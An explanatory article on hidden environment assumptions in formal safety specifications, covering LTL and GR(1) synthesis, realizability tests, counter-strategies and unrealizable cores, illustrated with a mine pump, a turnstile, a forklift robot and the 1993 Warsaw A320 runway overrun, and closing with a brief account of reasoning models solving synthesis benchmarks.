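# Hidden environment assumptions in safety specifications and how to find them

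## What a specification says about a system and its environment

A specification states precisely which behaviours of a system, over time, are acceptable. The systems considered here, which computer scientists call reactive or open, run indefinitely and keep exchanging signals with their surroundings. Examples include a lift controller, an arbiter that shares out access to a bus on a chip, and a supervisor program for a robot. A system's environment is everything outside it that supplies its inputs, including people, other programs and the physical world. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, define an open system as one whose environment neither the system nor its implementor controls, and they add that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. Whether an open system behaves as intended therefore depends partly on its environment, even when the specification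 mentions only the system.

Reactive synthesis is the branch of computer science that treats this dependence most exactly. It aims to construct a system automatically from its specification, or to prove that no such system exists. A synthesis program uses only the formulas in the specification, so a fact that every engineer takes for granted has no effect until somebody writes it down.

### Signals, steps and behaviours

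The simplest model in use divides time into steps and makes every signal true or false at each step. The environment sets the inputs and the system sets the outputs. A standard example is a mine pump. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1983 research on computer control. The pump keeps a mine from flooding, but mines also leak methane, and running the pump in methane risks an explosion. The controller reads two inputs, `highwater` and `methane`, and sets one output, `pump`.

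A behaviour is an infinite sequence of steps, each with a value for all three signals. One behaviour of the mine might begin like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `highwater` | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| `methane` | no | no | no | yes | no |
| `pump` | off | on | on | on | off |

The sequence is infinite because a controller has no planned last step. Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, define a specification as a set of such sequences. A system meets the specification if every possible sequence of inputs, combined with the system's outputs in response, belongs to that set.

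### Formulas about time

Nobody can list infinite sequences one by one, so people write formulas that pick them out. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, takes the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies) and adds operators for time:

- `G p` ("always") means that p holds at this step and at every later one. `G ¬methane` describes a mine that never has gas.
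- `F p` ("eventually") means that p holds at this step or at some later one. `F pump` means that the pump runs sooner or later, with no limit on how much later.
- `X p` ("next") means that p holds one step from now. `X highwater` means that the water is high at the next step.

The operators can be nested. `GF p`, "always eventually", means that at every step, another step with p still lies ahead. The operator `Y` ("yesterday") refers to the previous step, so `Y pump` means the pump was running then.

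That is enough to state the whole mine-pump specification, as Georgescu and colleagues give it:

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| High-water rule | `G (highwater → X pump)` | If the water is high, the pump is on at the next step |
| Methane rule | `G (methane → X ¬pump)` | If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step |
| Drainage assumption | `G ((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater)` | After two steps of pumping in a row, the water is not high |
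| No-overlap assumption | `G (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)` | High water and methane never occur at the same step |

The two rules are guarantees, conditions that the system must satisfy. The specification also relies on two assumptions, which are conditions on the environment's behaviour.

The five steps shown earlier satisfy all four formulas. The water is high from step 0 to step 2, so the pump has to run from step 1 to step 3. Pumping at steps 1 and 2 clears the water by step 3, and the methane at step 3 turns the pump off at step 4. The pump is still running in methane at step 3, which the methane rule allows because it takes effect one step late. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long a step lasts, which the formulas don't specify.

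### Safety properties and liveness properties

"Safety" has a technical meaning in this field, different from its everyday one. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), the standard paper on the kind of specification used for the pump, defines a safety property as one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing afterwards can undo it. All four pump formulas are safety properties. If the log has high water at step 7 and an idle pump at step 8, the controller has broken the high-water rule, whatever it does from step 9 onwards.

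By contrast, any finite log can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. For the pump, Georgescu and colleagues later add the liveness requirement that high water must always eventually clear. A log with a million steps of high water does not refute this requirement, since the water might drop at the next step.

A miner or a safety inspector would surely call that demand a matter of safety. The lift controller that Bloem and colleagues use as an example has a rule that the lift may not move up unless someone has pressed a button. That rule is a safety property in the technical sense, but breaking it harms nobody. A "safety specification" in the everyday sense, a document meant to keep people from harm, can contain both kinds of property and can fail through either.

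Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) gives another version of the pump specification, in which the water must never stay high for more than *w* cycles in a row. A finite log can show a violation of that objective. But a deadline also requires more precise assumptions, and this version needs three numbers that someone has to get from the mine: the minimum gap between methane leaks, the maximum length of each leak and the number of cycles within which the pump can bring the water down.

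### Satisfiable and realizable

A specification is satisfiable if at least one joint behaviour of system and environment fulfils it. It is realizable if some system can fulfil it whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. The gap between the two is easiest to see with one input and one output. Let `open` be an input that is true when a shared bus is available, and let `grant` be the output with which an arbiter hands the bus to a client. The specification has two parts:

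```
F grant                    (the arbiter grants access at some point)
G (¬open → ¬grant)         (it never grants access while the bus is locked)
```

This specification is satisfiable, since both formulas hold if the bus is available at step 0 and the arbiter grants access at step 0. It is not realizable, because the environment may keep the bus locked forever, which forces the arbiter to violate one of the formulas. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) illustrates the same point with a fuller arbiter that has two clients.

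A specification is satisfiable if at least one run meets it. To be realizable, it needs a fixed way of responding that meets it for every run of inputs, and each response can depend only on what has happened so far. For example, `G (grant ↔ X open)` requires a grant now exactly when the bus will be available at the next step. A person with a complete record of `open` could fill in the matching grants afterwards, but no arbiter can guarantee them during a run, because it must decide each grant before it sees the next value of `open`.

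In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) explain that satisfiability is enough for a closed system, which has no outside inputs, but an open system needs realizability. They name incomplete assumptions about the environment as a common reason for unrealizability, and had themselves produced several unrealizable specifications while formalising hardware designs.

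In the bus example, adding the assumption `F open`, that the bus is available at some point, makes the specification realizable, because the arbiter can wait for that moment and then grant access. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) states the general principle that narrowing the range of environments a system must cope with can make an unrealizable specification realizable. The added assumption does not improve the arbiter, but only reduces the set of environments the specification covers.

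### Synthesis as a game

The question goes back to 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method of deriving circuits from logical formulas. Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by recasting it as a game. Pnueli and Roni Rosner took up the problem for LTL in 1989. According to Bloem and colleagues, two earlier attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic had checked only whether a specification was satisfiable, and so overlooked that the environment acts as an adversary. Also in 1989, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper warned in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* against specifying the behaviour of a part of the universe outside the implementor's control. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that several people had reached this idea independently.

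The game has two players, the environment and the system, and never ends. At each step, the environment sets the inputs and then the system sets the outputs. The system wins if the resulting behaviour satisfies the specification. A winning strategy for the system is a rule that wins against every sequence of inputs, and is in effect the desired program. A specification is realizable exactly when such a strategy exists.

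Water and gas have no aims, but treating them as an opponent requires the system to cope with everything the assumptions permit, including the unluckiest sequence of events. Abadi and colleagues use a theorem about infinite games to show that, for practically any specification someone would want to write, either the system or the environment has a winning strategy. So if no system can meet the specification, the environment has a strategy that forces a violation whatever the system does. This is called a counter-strategy, and it gives the person debugging the specification something concrete to examine.

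The order of moves within a step can determine the outcome. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) explains that in specifications like the pump's, the environment usually moves first, so the system sees the current inputs before it responds. Other work lets the system move first. Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish the two orders by the machines that result. A Mealy machine reads each step's input before producing that step's output, whereas a Moore machine produces its output first.

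Under the assumption `F open`, the arbiter wins if it moves second, because it can wait until the bus is available. If it moves first, it loses even though the assumption holds, because the environment can lock the bus at any step where the arbiter grants access and open it at a step where the arbiter holds back. In a real device, the order of moves depends on whether the controller can read its sensor and act before the reading goes stale. This timing is represented in the choice of game, not in the formulas. The order doesn't matter for the pump, because both of its rules give the controller until the next step to respond.

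### Assumptions imply guarantees

A specification that contains assumptions has the form of an implication: if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold. Lamport, in a note on *Composing Specifications* (Lamport and Abadi, 1993), summarizes such a specification as "E implies M", where E covers the environment and M the system.

An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. If the environment breaks an assumption, the implication is true whatever the system does. So if methane and high water occur together even once, a pump controller can behave arbitrarily from then on and still count as correct under the plain implication. Georgescu and colleagues (2025) describe a controller's behaviour in that situation as undefined with respect to the original specification. This follows from the logical form, so it holds for any specification that makes its guarantees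 conditional in this way.

### The GR(1) form

Testing realizability for unrestricted LTL is extremely expensive, with a cost that in the worst case grows doubly exponentially in the length of the formula. Much practical work therefore uses a fragment named GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its specifications have six parts, three for each player:

```
(start_e ∧ G step_e ∧ GF a1 ∧ … ∧ GF am)
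      →  (start_s ∧ G step_s ∧ GF g1 ∧ … ∧ GF gn)
```

The subscript e marks the environment and s the system. The lift controller of Bloem and colleagues shows what goes where:

| Part | Environment (assumptions) | System (guarantees) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | No floor has a pending request | The lift is on the first floor |
| Step rules, under `G` | A request stays pending until the lift is at that floor, and then disappears | The lift moves at most one floor per step, and moves up only if some request is pending |
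| Recurring conditions, under `GF` | None | For each floor, again and again, either no request is pending or the lift is there |

Initial conditions restrict only the first step. Step rules relate each step to the next. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), whose software generates supervisor programs for robots, explain that the system's step rules may mention the next value of any signal, but the environment's may mention the next value of inputs only. The environment moves first, so its rules cannot require it to react to an output that does not exist yet. Recurring conditions express liveness, meaning what must happen infinitely often.

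The lift's recurring guarantee ensures that every request is eventually served only because the step rule keeps requests pending. If requests could instead lapse by themselves after a while, a lift that never leaves the first floor would satisfy the guarantee for every floor, because there would repeatedly be moments with no request pending. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether it ensures that passengers are served depends on an assumption about the buttons.

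If the GR(1) formula is read as a plain implication, it also lets a system break its step rules at step 5 because the environment will break an assumption at step 50. Bloem and colleagues use a stricter reading that rules this out. If the environment starts legally, the system must too. At each step, the system must follow its step rules as long as the environment has followed its own up to that point. Only the recurring guarantees depend on the environment's entire infinite future, including whether it meets the recurring assumptions. The synthesis program that Conner and colleagues use follows the same strict reading.

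All four pump formulas are step rules. The `Y` in the drainage assumption takes one extra bit of memory, which the form allows. The specification has no initial conditions, so the mine may be flooded at step 0. It also has no recurring conditions. The later requirement that high water always eventually clears would add one, since it is equivalent to `GF ¬highwater`. Georgescu and colleagues chose to encode it with an extra flag that goes up when the water is high, and a recurring guarantee that the flag is down infinitely often.

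These restrictions make the GR(1) realizability test tractable. Bloem and colleagues show that the effort grows with the product of the number of recurring assumptions, the number of recurring guarantees, and the square of the number of states. This is polynomial in the number of states, but *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) notes that the number of states is itself exponential in the number of signals. The pump's three signals give 8 combinations, and thirty would give over a billion.

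### Hidden assumptions

Under both assumptions, a simple controller meets the pump specification. If there is methane, it turns the pump off at the next step; if the water is high, it turns the pump on; otherwise it leaves the pump off. These instructions never conflict, because the no-overlap assumption excludes methane and high water occurring together.

A hidden assumption is one that a specification relies on but does not state. It can be a realizability assumption or a domain assumption. A realizability assumption is one without which no system could meet the specification. The no-overlap assumption would be a hidden assumption of this kind if it had been left out. A domain assumption is a fact about the world without which meeting the specification would not achieve the real goal. The drainage assumption is a domain assumption because it alone connects running the pump to a dry mine.

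A specification can include assumptions that are false in the real environment. Georgescu and colleagues say they exclude the overlap of methane and high water "for simplicity", but nothing about mines suggests that methane appears only when the water is low. In the 2026 paper, they warn that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, even though assumptions should describe the environment where the controller will run. A realizable specification also doesn't guarantee that the system will achieve its purpose. Conner and colleagues found that realizable specifications could yield robot supervisors that entered cycles from which the robot could no longer reach its goal.

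The two kinds of assumption also differ in how easy it is to detect that one is missing. A realizability test fails if the no-overlap assumption is left out of the pump specification. The test still succeeds without the drainage assumption and produces the same controller, which will keep running the pump at every step the rule requires while the water rises.

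## How a specification comes to depend on facts it does not state

The drainage assumption connects what the pump controller does with what the mine's owner wants. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a general account of such connections. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basics such as control and the meaning of requirements. They worked through a small example from start to finish in 1995 and published the full framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997.

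### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

The account has three parts, each with a letter:

- **R**, the requirement, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment.
- **S**, the specification, describes how the machine (the computer and its software) must behave where it meets the environment.
- **K**, the domain knowledge, consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.

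A specification is adequate if S and K together entail R:

```
S, K ⊢ R
```

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be proved from those on its left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. Requirements (R) and specifications (S) express wishes, whereas domain knowledge (K) is meant to be fact. The glossary in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, taken from the 1997 paper, explains the difference by grammatical mood. Domain knowledge is in the indicative and describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", while requirements and specifications are in the optative, the mood used for wishes.

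The worked example, by Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. (They write E for environment where later work has K.) One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine receives a signal when someone inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. No signal tells it that a visitor has entered. The requirement therefore concerns an event the machine cannot detect, and Jackson and Zave use facts about the turnstile to replace it with something the machine can do:

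1. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never exceed pushes. It is enough to stop pushes from exceeding coins.
2. The machine cannot make anyone pay, so it has to prevent pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier, at least as long as lock and unlock signals alternate. S therefore requires the signals to alternate and forbids unlocking when no paid entry is outstanding.
3. Once a push has used up the last coin, the machine must lock the barrier before the next push. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 pass before the next push. S therefore gives the machine 760 milliseconds to lock.

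The finished specification contains the number 760 but not the damping that justifies it. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that uses some of the allowed time, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. If the damper wears out and a second visitor can push after 500 milliseconds, a machine that waits 700 milliseconds before locking still satisfies S but lets that visitor in free.

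K drops out because a specification is meant to let a programmer build the machine "without further environment knowledge", as Jackson (1997) puts it in *The meaning of requirements*. Under Jackson and Zave's rules, S may mention only events that the machine shares with the environment, may constrain only those that the machine controls, and may refer only to the present and the past. So the programmer need not learn hydraulics, but someone testing the program against S has no reason to look at K. Jackson and Zave insist that engineers write down every environmental fact they use, but S looks the same whether or not they do. The assumptions in a GR(1) formula are the parts of K that someone did write into the specification.

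### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) has transcribed, gives the conditions under which the aircraft's logic allowed each braking device to work:

| Device | Effect | Condition |
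|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels on the wings rise and destroy lift | Both main shock absorbers are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both main legs turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The engines push against the direction of travel | Both main shock absorbers are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels slow down | The wheels on both main legs turn faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

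Such logic must let the spoilers and reversers work on the ground and keep them locked in the air. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the logic uses load and wheel speed. That works if an aircraft on the runway presses hard on both main legs or, for the spoilers and brakes, if its wheels spin up quickly. Teaching slides on the accident from Carnegie Mellon University list a similar assumption, "wheel is turning if and only if plane on the ground". The slides also give the wheel-speed alternative for the reversers, whereas the accident report gives it only for the spoilers.

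Several things were different that day. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, an abrupt change of wind, so the crew added about 20 knots to the approach speed. The wind had also shifted, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first. The runway had perhaps 3 or 4 millimetres of water on it, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn.

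Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated how this affected the load on the wheels. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. When the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left a little over 9 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have had to slow down for about four seconds to reach that load. In Leyman's analysis, the wheel-speed condition also failed because the tyres were aquaplaning, sliding on the water instead of spinning up. The spoilers would have removed the lift and pressed the wheels down, but they stayed locked because the lift was keeping weight off the wheels.

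The flight recorder gives the sequence almost second by second:

| Seconds after first touchdown | Event | Distance along runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main leg touches down | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 3 | Nose wheel touches down | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 4–5 | Crew moves the reverser levers to full | 1,113–1,197 m | 164–162 knots |
| 9 | Left main leg touches down; spoilers and reversers unlock | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
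| 11 | Spoilers fully out | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| About 13 | Wheel brakes begin to work | 1,830 m | 136 knots |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway | About 2,800 m | 72 knots |

The spoilers and reversers were delayed by 9 seconds, during which the aircraft covered 755 metres, and the wheel brakes were delayed by about 13 seconds. The pilot had tried the wheel brakes right after the first touch, found that they did nothing, and asked the other pilot for help. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

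Leyman estimates that if different logic had removed the delay and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. If it had also not aquaplaned, it would have stopped after 2,510 metres. The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, and listed the braking logic among the factors that affected the crew's actions. They thought the crew could and should have abandoned the landing. Leyman sees no point in isolating a single cause, since better speed control would also have prevented the accident.

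The assumption about load was plausible, since by Leyman's calculation the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left 3, and Flight 2904 was about 29 knots above the normal speed as it came in to land. So whether the braking logic was adequate depended on a speed limit in an airline's handbook. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and its logic released the devices under the conditions in its design. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the aircraft met its specification (S), but the domain knowledge behind it (K) was false, and the requirement (R) was not met.

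### How assumptions get in unseen

Automatic synthesis does not prevent this kind of failure. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes a robot built to carry cargo between stations. Its controller read a station sensor, two distance sensors and an emergency button, and commanded two wheel motors and a lift. Maoz and Ringert turned six informal requirements, such as "Do not run into obstacles", into a specification with 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees. The software produced a controller in about two seconds, but when they ran it on the real robot, several of the assumptions turned out to be false.

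The station sensor detects stations by measuring the brightness of the ground. Maoz and Ringert assumed that its reading would not change while the robot stood still. A stationary robot cannot leave a station, so this assumption would hold if the sensor were always correct. In one run, however, the sensor falsely reported a station and the robot stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading was correct, so the reading changed while the robot was stationary. This violated the assumption, and the controller went into an endless loop of stopping.

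The distance sensor caused the opposite failure. At the edge of its range, it flickered between "blocked" and "clear", which violated an assumption that the robot would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. After that, the robot drove forward without stopping for obstacles. As at Warsaw, the logic treated a signal as the condition it was supposed to indicate.

**Simplified models.** An early version of the forklift specification assumed that turning clears the distance sensor:

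```
G (turning → X clear)
```

Maoz and Ringert inspected the resulting controller and were satisfied with it, but in the lab the robot drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped. A weaker assumption, that turning *eventually* leads to a clear sensor, allows for corners. However, the robot then turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away, because the new formula guaranteed that the sensor would eventually clear after a single turn, whether or not the robot did anything more.

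The final version assumes that the robot will have a clear path if it backs up or turns, unless it then stops or drives forward. The robot can no longer rely on this assumption while standing still. Each formula models the same room, and the faults in the first two became apparent only when the robot ran.

**Order and speed.** Jackson and Zave describe a common convention, the reactive systems hypothesis, by which the machine responds to each event before the next one occurs. This spares engineers from reasoning about real time, but it also assumes that events do not come too quickly. The first forklift controller paused for two seconds after every step, long enough for the robot to finish lifting or turning, but the pause was not in the formulas. Without it, the same controller drove the robot over cargo it should already have lifted. The robot also began lowering cargo at a station, left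 before it had finished, and then tried to avoid the descending cargo as an obstacle.

Maoz and Ringert wrote a second version without the pause, adding a signal from the lift motor to acknowledge each finished action. This time they discovered a hidden assumption before the robot moved, because the specification was unrealizable. The software produced a counter-strategy with 3,735 states, too large for their tools to explore interactively, so they worked through the printed text by hand. They found that the environment could acknowledge the same lift twice in a row. Each acknowledgement switched the controller's record between "loaded" and "empty", so the second one cancelled the first. They had assumed that a motor reports each action only once, and had to add that to the specification.

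A specification can depend on how other people behave. Jackson and Zave's second requirement for the turnstile is that anyone who has paid may enter. No machine can meet this requirement if it is read strictly, because a queue or a police cordon may stand in the way. They therefore require only that the machine itself not prevent entry, so whether paying visitors get in depends on other people. The Warsaw braking logic also depended on the pilots who chose the approach speed and the people who set its limit.

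Georgescu and colleagues (2026) give a version of the bus arbiter in which a third party, such as a user, can lock the bus. The specification assumes this never happens. The arbiter must eventually serve every request, so it depends completely on the third party not locking the bus.

Georgescu and colleagues say openly that they add that assumption to make the specification realizable. Nothing about users or buses supports it. It is also stronger than necessary, since the bus would only need to become available again and again. This is a small example of the practice they warn against, choosing assumptions to suit the controller.

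The notation can also limit which facts an engineer writes down. Maoz and Ringert wanted their forklift to leave a station only with cargo on board, but this requirement was unrealizable. They thought it reasonable to assume that the robot could find cargo at every station, but expressing this in GR(1) was too complicated. So they weakened the guarantee, and the finished robot may leave a station without cargo. Another engineer could just as easily have written a simpler assumption that was false.

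### Valid proofs from false assumptions

Software can check the entailment itself. Talk slides from MIT give the example of a controller that must cut the power before anyone can touch a live source. The check first failed because nobody had recorded that the power is initially off. After that was fixed, it failed again because the controller cut the power too late. The slides propose a new domain assumption that would allow the proof to succeed, but the check does not establish that the assumption is true of the actual device. If people can reach the source faster than the assumption allows, somebody could still get a shock even though the proof is valid.

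A proof that the specification S and the environment assumptions K together entail the requirement R does not establish that K is true. Synthesis can add a proof that the program meets S, but that does not test K either. Both proofs can therefore be valid while K is false and the system fails to meet R.

Checking K takes observation and people who know the domain. The 2025 survey *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* finds that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge. Jackson and Zave note that seeing two pushes in a row at the turnstile would have refuted their claim that pushes and entries alternate. They learned about the damping by investigating the mechanism. But observation helps only if it covers the conditions in which the assumption might fail. The Warsaw aircraft had completed 6,721 flights, but a normal landing puts enough weight on both legs, so it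 could not have shown that the assumption about load was false.

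## Testing whether any system could meet the specification

People can check an assumption against the world only if they know they are making it. A realizability test can reveal some unwritten assumptions. If the test shows that no system could meet the specification, either the guarantees demand too much or a missing assumption lets in an environment that the specification's author never had in mind. The forklift specification, for example, allowed the lift motor to acknowledge the same lift twice.

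### Solving a safety game

If a specification contains only safety properties, the test is a short algorithm. It works on the states of the game, where a state records everything the rules need to know about the present and the past. For the mine pump, that is four facts: whether the water is high, whether there is methane, whether the pump is on, and whether it was on one step earlier. This gives 16 states. The algorithm has three steps:

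1. Start with all states that do not already violate a guarantee.
2. Delete every state from which some permitted move by the environment leaves the system no permitted reply inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) defines the deletion with an operator, Pre. In symbols, the calculation is:

```
Pre(Z)  =  the states s such that
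           for every permitted environment move from s,
           some permitted system reply leads into Z

Z0      =  all non-violating states
Z(i+1)  =  Zi ∩ Pre(Zi)
```

The set can only shrink and there are finitely many states, so the calculation always ends. The states that remain form the winning region. From any of them, the system can always reply with a move that keeps the game inside the region, so it never has to break a rule. The specification is realizable if the system can start in the winning region whatever the environment's first move is.

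A failed test also yields a counter-strategy. As *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains, if the system cannot force the game into a set of states, the environment can keep the game out of that set. *AbsSynthe* (2014) therefore calculates from the environment's side. It starts with the violating states and adds every state from which the environment can force the game into one already collected. This divides the states in the same way as calculating from the system's side.

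The counter-strategy follows from the order of the deletions. If the algorithm deleted a state in round 4, the environment has a move there after which every permitted reply leads to a state deleted in an earlier round. The environment can force a violation within four moves by repeating this.

### The mine pump without the no-overlap assumption

Suppose that nobody had written down the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. The two rules then make these demands on the pump:

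| `highwater` | `methane` | Pump at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | On or off |
| yes | no | Must be on |
| no | yes | Must be off |
| yes | yes | Must be both on and off |

Only the last combination is impossible to satisfy. The environment's whole counter-strategy is to choose it at step 0, because whatever the controller does at step 1 then breaks one of the rules.

An engineer might hope to avoid this without the missing assumption. The specification could require the mine to start dry and free of gas. Or the controller could pump constantly, since the drainage assumption rules out high water after two steps of pumping. The full run of the algorithm shows that neither idea works:

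| Round | States deleted | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 4 with high water and methane | No pump setting satisfies both rules at the next step | 12 |
| 2 | 9 more, in which the pump has not just run for two steps | The environment can bring high water and methane together at the next step | 3 |
| 3 | 1 more, with methane after two steps of pumping | The pump has to stop, which leads to a state deleted in round 2 | 2 |
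| 4 | The last 2, with no methane after two steps of pumping | The environment can release methane, which leads to a state deleted in round 2 or 3 | 0 |

Round 2 eliminates the state in which the mine is dry and gas-free and the pump is idle. Constant pumping delays the violation by two moves. The environment releases methane, waits one step while the pump must be off, and then sends high water and methane together.

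With the no-overlap assumption restored, the four states deleted in round 1 cannot occur. The algorithm then deletes none of the other 12, which form the winning region. Any controller that stays inside this region is correct. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a controller may also pump when the water is not high, which could save money if the price of electricity varies.

The counter-strategy identifies an event that the specification cannot handle, but not what is wrong with the specification. If methane and high water never coincide in this mine, an assumption is missing; otherwise, the guarantees conflict and one of them has to be weakened. In that case, Georgescu and colleagues weaken the high-water rule so that it applies only when there is no methane, because they consider pumping in methane the greater danger. Someone who knows the mine has to choose between the two repairs,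 even when a program generates candidate assumptions from the counter-strategy.

### Recurring conditions and the cost of the test

Recurring conditions need a longer calculation, because no finite sequence of moves can violate them. For GR(1), Bloem and colleagues use three nested loops. The outer loop deletes states, as in the safety game. The two inner loops determine which states to keep. Taking the recurring guarantees in turn, they look for states from which the system can do one of two things:

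- reach, in finitely many steps, a state where the guarantee holds and from which it can go on to the next guarantee
- keep the game forever in states where one of the recurring assumptions is false.

The second option is there because the system owes the recurring guarantees only if the environment meets the recurring assumptions.

For unrestricted LTL, the classical method first translates the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the behaviours satisfying the formula. It then converts this into a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible next state for each input. Each step can increase the automaton's size exponentially, so the final size can grow like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. According to Bloem and colleagues, this result gave synthesis a reputation for being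 hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

GR(1) avoids both translations because its users write each part of the specification in a form that is already deterministic, which keeps the running time polynomial in the number of states. There can still be billions of states, so practical tools represent whole sets of states as formulas and carry out each round of deletions on the formulas, rather than listing states one by one.

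### Finding the conflict in a large specification

The pump's counter-strategy is a single move, but the forklift's had 3,735 states. *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications* (2017) introduces a more compact representation that describes sets of states symbolically and includes notes on how the environment forces the violation. Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert tested it on 14 unrealizable specifications for Lego robots and on benchmarks from the literature. In most cases it was much smaller than the ordinary counter-strategy, and they report that computing it was "orders of magnitude faster".

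Another approach is to cut down the specification. An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that no system can meet, but which becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. Maoz and Shalom, in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, illustrate this with a lift that serves three floors. Its nine guarantees look harmless, but the specification is unrealizable. One core consists of three of them:

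- The lift starts on the first floor.
- It does not move up unless there is a request.
- It visits the second floor again and again.

If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave the first floor. The core contains only guarantees, not the missing assumption, but the assumption is easier to see with three rules than with nine. If people keep pressing buttons, the lift can use each request to move up one floor and meet all nine guarantees.

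A program finds a core by repeating the realizability test. Adding a guarantee never makes an unrealizable specification realizable, so the program can remove a batch of guarantees and test the rest. If the rest is still unrealizable, the batch was not needed for the conflict. Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore algorithm begins with the recurring guarantees, because tests with fewer of them usually run faster.

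Maoz and Shalom evaluated QuickCore on 40 unrealizable robot specifications written by third-year students and on artificially enlarged hardware specifications. In the students' specifications, a core typically contained about 5 of 25 guarantees. QuickCore saved the most time on the hardest cases. On student specifications that took the standard method more than 100 seconds, it took 1.5% as long on average. It was often slower on those that the standard method finished within a tenth of a second, but there the difference hardly matters. They did not test whether engineers who see a core find the mistake sooner.

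Finding one core may not be enough, since 28 of the 40 specifications had several and five had at least 50. The lift has six, and dropping the rule about the second floor resolves only some of them. The rule against moving up without a request is the only guarantee in all six, so it is the only one whose removal alone makes the specification realizable.

In *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem search for such repairs directly. They define a diagnosis as a smallest set of guarantees or output signals that the engineer can relax to resolve every conflict at once. They tested this on 30 variants of two hardware specifications with deliberately introduced faults. Searching for one-element diagnoses left 40% fewer suspects than a single core but took about five times as long.

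Könighofer and colleagues do not look for faults among the assumptions, because every assumption would count as a diagnosis. Replacing any one of them with an assumption that can never be true makes the whole specification realizable. Excluding the assumptions makes their method less useful when the real fault is a missing assumption. When they added a faulty safety rule to their buffer specifications, the method narrowed the suspects to that rule and at most one output signal. When they instead removed an assumption, ten suspects remained, none of them faulty.

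### Reasoning models and checked counter-strategies

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) instead applies general-purpose reasoning models to unrestricted LTL. These are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning model reads the specification and writes a circuit design. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a design, then either proves the design correct or returns a behaviour that violates the specification. If there is a violation, the reasoning model is shown it and tries again.

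The test set was the 1,586 problems of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, with names and comments removed to avoid giving hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 on its first attempt and 1,467 after up to two rounds of correction. The best dedicated tool, which had won the competition, solved 1,297. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 with its reasoning switched off.

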